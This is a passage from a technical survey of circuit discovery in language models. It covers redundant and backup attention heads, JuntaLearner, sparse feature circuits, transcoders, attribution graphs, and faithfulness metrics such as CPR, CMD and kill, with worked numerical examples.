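The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Patching one head at a time gives both heads in the top row a score of zero, so any threshold discards them both. Gradients don't help much. If b were 0.9 instead, the gradient-based scores would be 1 for a and still 0 for b, although removing a would lower the output by only 0.1.

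A mask learner would keep only one of the two heads, because dropping both would raise the loss and keeping both would increase the size penalty without lowering the loss. The finished circuit would do the task but leave out half of the mechanism.

Bhaskar and colleagues saw possible signs of this when they removed edges one at a time from their circuits and from the full model. Every edge that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges that made no difference to the model had a small effect on the circuit. They suggest that the circuit may have lost backups that the model still had.

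#### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of logic gates. They treat max(a, b) as an OR gate, min(a, b) as an AND gate and a + b as an ADDER. They used ACDC to look for all three in the IOI circuit and compared the results with the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned to its heads.

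The inputs to an AND gate almost always came from heads with different functions, which makes sense if a later step needs several kinds of information at once. OR gates covered the shortest distances, usually linking functions in nearby layers. This fits the name movers in layers 9 and 10, whose backups are in layers 9 to 11. ADDER gates covered the longest distances and often combined MLP outputs from early and late layers.

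Patching in both directions can help tell AND gates from OR gates, because noising finds the inputs to an AND gate and denoising finds those to an OR gate, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case.

#### Backups that do nothing until something breaks

Self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, makes the problem harder. In max(a, b), both heads are already active. In other cases a backup contributes only after the primary component has gone, which can be written as

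output = a + (1 − a) × b

With a = b = 1, b has no influence on the output and its gradient is zero, so in an ordinary run it looks exactly like a component that has nothing to do with the task. But if a falls to 0, b supplies the whole output. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave roughly like this.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, traced the difficulty to the quantity that activation patching estimates. Using its definition from causal mediation analysis, they found that the effect of patching one component includes interaction effects, which depend on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, these interactions caused patching to miss some components and overestimate the importance of others.

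They also argue that the obvious remedies, changing the estimator or the unit of analysis, fail in predictable ways. In the toy functions, for example, measuring a while b is switched off gives the right answer for max(a, b) but a score of zero for min(a, b). Treating a and b as one unit gives an effect of 1 for both functions, so the score doesn't distinguish two heads that back each other up from two that need each other.

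Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups directly. They remove a primary set of components P, then measure how much more each remaining component c matters than it did before:

growth(c) = effect of removing c once P is gone − effect of removing c from the intact model

In the self-repair example with P = {a}, removing b has an effect of 0 before a is removed and 1 after, so b's growth score is 1. An irrelevant component has an effect of 0 both times, so its score is 0. The growth score equals the interaction between the component and the removed set.

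On IOI, Gong and colleagues recovered the known backup heads after removing the primary ones, and confirmed by intervention that those heads took part in the repair. They also used the method to complete circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. However, the method can only find backups for a primary set that has already been identified, and it removes components by setting them to zero, which is the kind of ablation most open to the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

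### JuntaLearner

Testing every possible set would avoid the need for a known primary set, but 144 heads have more than 10^43 subsets. Even testing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. In the paper's main experiments, the candidates are attention heads, and each has a trainable number that controls how often it appears in a set. One training step works as follows.

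1. Add random noise to every head's number and take the k highest as the set to test.
2. Choose some of the heads downstream of the set to pin. The researcher decides in advance whether to pin none, half or all of them.
3. Run the original prompt with the set at its counterfactual values and the pinned heads at their original values, while everything else recomputes. The score is the drop in logit difference.
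4. Adjust the numbers so that sets with large drops become more likely.

In the forward pass, each head is either in the set or out of it. Only the backward pass treats this choice as continuous, so that training can use gradients.

#### Why it pins components

Pinning comes from philosophical work on causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

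The self-repair formula works the same way. The backup's contribution, (1 − a) × b, is 0 on the original prompt, and with it pinned there, removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0. Pinning doesn't help with max(a, b), because b's original value is already 1, so the output still stays at 1 when a is removed. That kind of redundancy can be detected only by putting both heads in the same set.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues demonstrate the effect on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

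| Group of heads | Scored alone | With interactions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Scored alone, the backups appear about five times as important as the name movers they back up. When downstream heads can no longer compensate, the name movers score much higher than the backups. The backups' score of 0.74 also suggests that they are at least partly active in ordinary runs, since patching a head that did nothing would have no effect.

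#### Starting with large sets

JuntaLearner starts with large sets of heads and shrinks them during training, because with one head per set it would miss redundancy, as ordinary patching does. The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 on GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 on Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and smaller sets help to separate the heads responsible from those that happened to be in the same set. Training moves to the next size early if the leading heads have stopped changing.

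Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank all the heads in a single run by adding up the gradients recorded during training, after rescaling each step and capping unusually large values. They describe the rescaling and capping as engineering choices that don't follow from the theory. They don't rank heads by the final trained numbers because their optimiser rescales every update, so a head with a small but steady effect can end up level with one that has a large effect.

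#### How much the sets and the pinning help

The experiments support the two main ideas less firmly than the IOI example does. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 572 training runs to estimate the effect of each setting. Shrinking sets did better than single heads on all three models and all three measures of circuit quality, but each of the nine estimated gains was smaller than its uncertainty (one standard deviation). Averaged over fifteen combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner's default settings performed about as well as ranking single heads by exact patching.

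Pinning every eligible head made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, and the defaults for both models pin nothing. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that sampling sets and pinning components partly serve the same purpose, which may be why adding pinning often doesn't help.

JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution also have opposite training objectives. JuntaLearner patches the chosen set to damage the output as much as possible, while Matryoshka Attribution patches everything else to find a set that preserves the output. With max(a, b), keeping head a alone preserves the output, so Matryoshka Attribution gains nothing by adding b, but JuntaLearner must patch both heads to do any damage. With min(a, b), patching either head destroys the output, so JuntaLearner needs only one, while Matryoshka Attribution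 must keep both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried two scores that combined removing a set with restoring it, and neither did better than removal alone.

#### Training time

Exact patching takes longer on models with more heads, while JuntaLearner trains for a fixed number of steps regardless of head count. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching, which takes only seconds to minutes on models of that size. JuntaLearner's times are for a single training run and exclude the search for good settings, which covered 158 configurations on Llama alone.

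## Circuits built from learned features, neurons and sparse weights

A single attention head or MLP block can do several unrelated jobs, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller units.

Single neurons often have the same problem, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread concepts over several neurons. Suppose a model with two neurons uses the activations (1, 0) for surnames, (0, 1) for dates and (0.7, 0.7) for computer code. Neuron 1 is active for both surnames and code, so finding it in a circuit doesn't reveal which of the two matters. But the three directions differ, so a method that looks for directions can tell the concepts apart as long as few of them occur together.

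### Sparse feature circuits

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained them on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. An autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = f1 × v1 + f2 × v2 + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, or feature, and each f is that feature's activity on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. There are 64 times as many features as entries in x, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active at once.

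Marks and colleagues made every feature and every error a node in the graph. If an activation x is (2.0, 1.0) and the features add up to (1.9, 0.7), the error node holds the remaining (0.1, 0.3). The features and the error together equal x, so the model's output stays the same. An error node can have an indirect effect like any other node, and it joins the circuit if that effect is above the threshold. However, it is a whole vector with no interpretation. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

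Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, scoring nodes with integrated gradients. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes kept most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to keep half. The comparison is a little unfair because one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

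The circuit they interpreted in detail was less faithful. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". They raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. This left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuit has two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help to carry this information to the end of the clause.

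A separate experiment gives better evidence that people can interpret the features correctly. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. They gave up trying this with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

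### Transcoders

Autoencoder features describe the activations before and after an MLP block, but not the computation that connects them. A feature's influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of that influence depends on the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a Polish-surname feature. Patching may show that this feature activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

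A transcoder avoids this by imitating the block. It takes the block's input x and predicts the block's output through a wide layer of features:

z = ReLU(E × x + b1)
prediction = D × z + b2

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between the prediction and the block's real output, plus a penalty on the total activity in z. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output.

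The contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

contribution = zi × (di · ej)

where di is the first feature's decoder vector and ej is the second's encoder vector. Only zi depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6 when zi is 2 and 1.5 when zi is 5, and the 0.3 holds for every prompt. When the influence passes through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's attention weight and value and output matrices. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find its largest contributors, and repeat the process for each of those.

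The fixed part can be informative before anyone runs the model on a prompt. For example, multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than autoencoder features. They judged 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. That difference is too small to favour either kind.

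### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest version for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts excluded any that the original model got wrong, as well as easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident. Agreement this low makes the replacement model a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study.

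1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. They run the replacement model with those values held fixed.
3. At each layer and token, they add the error, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is also much simpler, because the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. The effect of feature s on the input to feature t is

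effect = (activity of s) × w

where w adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of the effects that reach it from other features, from the prompt's token embeddings and from the errors.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which typically reduces the amount of behaviour it explains by 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram.

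#### A graph for an invented acronym

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

1. At each of these words, features for the word become active.
2. Attention heads carry information from the word to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote answers with the word's first letter in the correct place.
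3. These features activate a "say DAG" feature, and they also raise the score of "DAG" directly.

Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to an acronym that already begins with N. They raise the score of "DAG" too.

As an invented example of what the edges mean, suppose the "say DAG" feature receives 3.0 from the features for D, 2.5 from those for A, 2.0 from those for G and −0.5 from errors, for a total input of 7.0. Doubling the activity of the D features would raise this total to 10.0 in the corrected model. In the original model, the same change could also alter where later heads attend, so the real effect might differ.

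The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph leaves out because the attention weights are fixed. The graph can show that information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Digital".

The corrected model matches the original's output because of the added errors, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test whether they do by changing features' activity in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. They report that the two generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

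Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for open models with a free library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

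### Pruning before interpreting

Interpreting millions of transcoder features takes a lot of compute, even when a language model writes the descriptions. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) therefore first selects the features that matter for a task and describes only those. It scores each feature at each token by attribution patching, summing the feature's estimated effects on all the layers it writes to, and keeps the highest-scoring ones on each prompt.

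They also tried to keep features that matter mainly in combination. They measured the interaction between each feature near the cut-off and the features already in the circuit, and raised its score if the two restored more of the behaviour together than separately. One feature kept this way in Llama-3.2-1B responds to tokens that start with J, and it strengthened the effect of a later feature for given names. The adjustment never lowers a score, so it does not penalise redundant features.

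On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, with 50 features per prompt, the adjustment reduced the average KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22. The unadjusted method reached 1.22 with 75 features, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduces the work of interpretation by 33%. But the limit of 50 applies to each prompt, while the work depends on the number of different features across all the prompts. The saving is 33% only if that number also falls by 33%.

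These circuits also fail to reproduce much of the model's behaviour. With 200 features per prompt, faithfulness on IOI averaged 0.43 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.55 for Gemma-2-2B. Random selection needed about 4,000 active features to match the divergence that Chen and colleagues reached with 100.

A method like ACDC, which tests features by replacing them one at a time, was less successful. Other features compensated for the replaced one so well that only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect, and the method could not rank the rest. Such self-repair can therefore hide important units in feature-level circuits too.

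### Circuits of plain neurons

The case for learned features depends partly on neurons being a poor alternative. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. The 1,500 "neurons" in the comparison by Marks and colleagues were entries of output vectors, such as the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead use the activations inside the MLP block, after the nonlinear function and before the block's second weight matrix.

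The second matrix mixes these activations. If one neuron has an activation of 2 and its weights in that matrix are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, it changes three entries of the output, by 1.0, −0.6 and 0.8. A circuit made of output entries must include all three to capture that one neuron's effect.

Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuits and 40 others to test them. Circuits of inner activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries with similar results. When scored with integrated gradients, the inner-activation circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of features from published autoencoders for the same model, but scoring with RelP removed this difference. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly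 perfectly faithful, and removing these neurons eliminated almost all of the behaviour. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

The test replaces only MLP neurons and leaves every attention head running, so these 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The finding shows that the behaviour depends on few neurons, not that each one has a clear meaning.

To study what the neurons in a circuit mean, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a task Anthropic had already studied with a cross-layer transcoder. Their search found 257 neurons, and they chose 23 that had helpful automatic descriptions. They sorted these into the same six groups that Anthropic had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

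Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

A researcher can do all this without training a transcoder, and has no reconstruction errors to explain. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder with neurons selected by activation size, but not with neurons traced by the same gradient method. It is therefore unclear how much the transcoder helps make attribution graphs easy to interpret.

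### Features and single concepts in MIB

MIB separately tests how well autoencoder features locate a single concept. Mueller and colleagues start with a guess about the algorithm a model uses. For 17 + 25, the algorithm might carry a 1 from the units column to the tens column, while for 30 + 47 it carries nothing. If certain features store the carried digit, replacing their values during 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

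The table gives average scores across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B for three of the concepts.

| Units swapped | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Carried digit | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the concept | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Plain dimensions of the hidden vector | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Autoencoder features | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| The whole vector | 47 | 35 | 53 |

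A trained mask selected both the plain dimensions and the autoencoder features, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The features did no better than the dimensions, and usually a little worse. Every method scored fairly low on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for it, or may represent it nonlinearly, and they hope that more complex feature spaces will do better.

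Mueller and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the plain dimensions of the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues used inner MLP activations. The two results therefore don't confirm each other, although both count against autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues' test covers concepts that researchers chose in advance. It used published autoencoders for only two models, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and did not include transcoders. Its scoring also didn't reward features for being few in number or easy to interpret, which are the main advantages that Marks and colleagues claim for them. A person who doesn't know which concept to look for may still learn more from a list of features than from a list of dimensions.

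### Training a model with sparse weights

All of these approaches start with a trained model and look for better units to describe it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero.

Training a sparse model removes most connections by setting their weights to zero, so each neuron can interact directly with only a few others. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron has a weight for every entry of the residual stream, and a researcher has to decide which connections are too weak to matter. The researcher has far fewer of these decisions to make in a sparse model. The circuit can then use the model's own neurons and weights, with no autoencoder, transcoder or error nodes.

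A circuit found in a sparse model explains only that model. An ordinary model trained on the same text might do the task differently, so researchers would need separate evidence that the two share a mechanism. Sparse weights also restrict what a network of a given size can compute.

### Why these circuits are hard to compare with circuits of heads

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads, but an attribution graph has no nodes for heads and instead includes their contributions in the edges between features. An attribution graph for an IOI prompt could show that information about "Mary" reaches the end of the sentence, but it would leave out the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. A head-level circuit includes that step but may treat a whole MLP block as one node or leave out the MLP blocks. Neither circuit contains the other, so comparing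 their node counts or overlap would mean little.

Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare. Researchers test a head-level circuit by ablating the rest of the original model. A feature-level circuit can keep error nodes, which may carry much of the behaviour without explaining any of it. In an attribution graph, error nodes have no incoming edges, so the behaviour can't be traced back past them. Leaving the error nodes out lowers the score, but part of that drop comes from the autoencoder or transcoder rather than the choice of circuit.

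A replacement model can also produce the same output as the original model through different steps. For example, if three consecutive MLP blocks each strengthen the same signal, a cross-layer transcoder could use one feature that writes to all three layers. The graph would then show one step where the original model has three. This may be a helpful simplification, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know which layers strengthen the signal.

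An attribution graph describes one prompt, while Wang and colleagues based the IOI circuit on averages over many sentences. An average can hide differences between prompts, and a single graph may depend on details that other prompts don't share. Marks and colleagues stayed closer to the head-level approach by averaging each node's effect in their feature circuits over a set of similar sentences. Transcoder weights could help because they are the same for every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights alone were often harder to interpret than the graphs, because unrelated features interfere with each other. They did use the weights to work out how a model adds small numbers.

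## How the quality of a circuit is measured

A circuit, whether made of heads or features, is a claim about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Researchers test the claim by removing (ablating) either everything outside the circuit or the circuit itself, then measuring the effect on the output. The score depends on the details of the test as well as on the circuit.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues calculate it as

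f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The metric m is the average logit difference. m(N) is its value for the full model, m(C) its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) its value for the "empty circuit", where every component is ablated. The circuit's score is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)), which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

The invented IOI prompt in the first section had a logit difference of 4.0, and its counterfactual had −4.0. Giving every component its counterfactual value makes the model behave as it does on the counterfactual prompt, so m(∅) is −4.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.8, and one with 5.6 has a faithfulness of 1.2. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers.

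Other researchers calculate faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by dividing m(C) by m(N), with no baseline. That formula would give the invented circuit 60%, not 80%. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues measure the distance between the circuit's score and the model's, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit.

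A circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

### One circuit, many scores

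*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six choices behind any ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair one on the counterfactual
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

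Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated the nodes outside it by replacing each node's activation with its mean at that token position. The table shows the scores Miller and colleagues got when they changed one part of this procedure.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
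|---|---|
| Ablate edges, not nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from another prompt, not means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges between heads at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their claim most closely. The median score under this test was well above 100%. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts.

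The choice of replacement value can change even the score a model gets when every component is replaced. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B helps the model recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues set every component to its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values carry a signal for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with those values. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were looking for where recall happens, not for a full circuit.

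Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. Their one firm recommendation is to test a circuit at the level at which it was defined, so a circuit of edges should be tested by ablating edges.

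Seth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. This claim goes further than the experiments, which mainly show changes in the scores of individual circuits. But those changes are a good reason for their toolkit to report several diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still be a poor account of the model. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

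In the earlier max(a, b) example, either head alone is enough, so a circuit with only a is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because it omits b. Removing a from both the circuit and the full model shows this, since the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model's stays at 1. A circuit with both heads is complete but fails a minimality test that removes one head at a time, because neither removal changes the output. Wang and colleagues tested completeness and minimality by searching over sets of components, which is laborious.

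Shi and colleagues replaced that search with three statistical tests.

- **Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the full model, each should score higher than the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores. Any relationship means that the rest of the model still holds information about the task, so the circuit is incomplete.
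- **Minimality.** Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed single edges from them, which showed how much the score changes when an edge is presumably irrelevant. A circuit fails if it has an edge whose removal does not stand out from at least 90% of these random removals.

They applied the tests to two programs compiled with Tracr and four circuits that researchers had found by hand.

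| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and Docstring circuits come from toy transformers, while IOI and Greater-Than come from GPT-2 small. So in this sample, no circuit from a full pretrained model passed any of the tests.

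The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that falls slightly short of the model on every prompt therefore fails, but one that makes large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss a real one.

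Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those of the IOI circuit without reducing faithfulness. This lack of minimality matters because Conmy and colleagues had used both circuits as the ground truth for evaluating ACDC. A method could score lower on that evaluation for leaving out edges that do nothing.

The circuits found by hand are still far better than chance. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, probably because the random circuits lack at least a few edges that the behaviour needs. Ablating any of the four circuits did more harm than ablating random edges outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit with counterfactual values did even more harm than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when the ablation used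 zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

### A common measure of size

Faithfulness usually improves as a circuit grows, so a fair comparison has to take size into account. A circuit of 20 heads and one of 1,000 edges have no obvious common unit. Mueller and colleagues convert both into a weighted edge count:

size(C) = Σ (share of u's neurons that are in the circuit)

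where the sum runs over the edges from each node u to a later node v in the circuit. A "neuron" here is one entry of the node's output vector. Including a node means including all its outgoing edges. If a node has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps a quarter of its neurons, it adds 25 to the count. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the full model gives the circuit's size as a proportion.

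As a result, including a head adds many more edges in early layers than in late ones. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer feeds 409 later inputs, which is more than 1% of all the edges in the graph. A head in the last layer feeds only two, the last MLP block and the logits. A node-level circuit limited to 1% of the edges therefore cannot contain any first-layer head, although an edge-level circuit could keep the few connections from that head that matter. Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason that node-level methods score poorly in MIB, so the low scores do not show that these methods rank the nodes badly.

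### CPR and CMD

A discovery method that scores every edge can produce a circuit of any size. Mueller and colleagues therefore evaluate the method over a range of sizes and not at one threshold. They take circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, calculate the faithfulness of each and join the results into a curve. With k as the proportion of edges kept,

CPR = ∫ f(Ck) dk
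CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Ck)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (the integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues approximate each area by multiplying the width of every interval by the average height at its two ends.

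Suppose one method's faithfulness is 0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.0 at sizes of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% (all values invented).

| Interval | Width | Average f | Adds to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Adds to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10–20% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 20–50% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 50–100% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
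| Total | 1.0 | | 1.19 | | 0.29 |

A second method also reaches 1.0 at 10% but then stays there, so its CPR is 0.95 and its CMD is 0.05. The overshooting method scores better on CPR but much worse on CMD.

Overshoot is the only thing that can make the two metrics disagree. If a curve never exceeds 1, CMD is simply 1 − CPR. In general,

CMD = 1 − CPR + 2 × (area under the curve and above 1)

In the example, the area above 1 is 0.24, and 1 − 1.19 + 0.48 = 0.29. CPR suits a researcher who wants the components that help the model do the task, while CMD suits one who wants everything that affects the behaviour, including the components that hinder it.

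The overshoot can be large. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, so the circuits' logit difference, measured relative to the empty circuit's, was on average more than three times the full model's. The same report gives EAP-IG a CMD of 0.04 on that task and model. One curve cannot have both values, because an average height of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. The two scores must therefore come from different circuits, presumably with edges chosen by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

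### Kill, net and the recognition score

Both metrics measure what a circuit can do alone. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed three more measures in their paper on JuntaLearner. One of them, kill, measures how much the model depends on the circuit:

kill(C) = (m(N) − m(N without C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

"N without C" is the full model with the circuit's components set to their counterfactual values and everything else recomputed. The candidate components are attention heads, so the empty circuit here has every head at its counterfactual value. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 normally, −4.0 with every head patched, and 0 with only the circuit patched. Kill is then the 4.0 drop from patching the circuit divided by the 8.0 drop from patching every head, which is 0.5.

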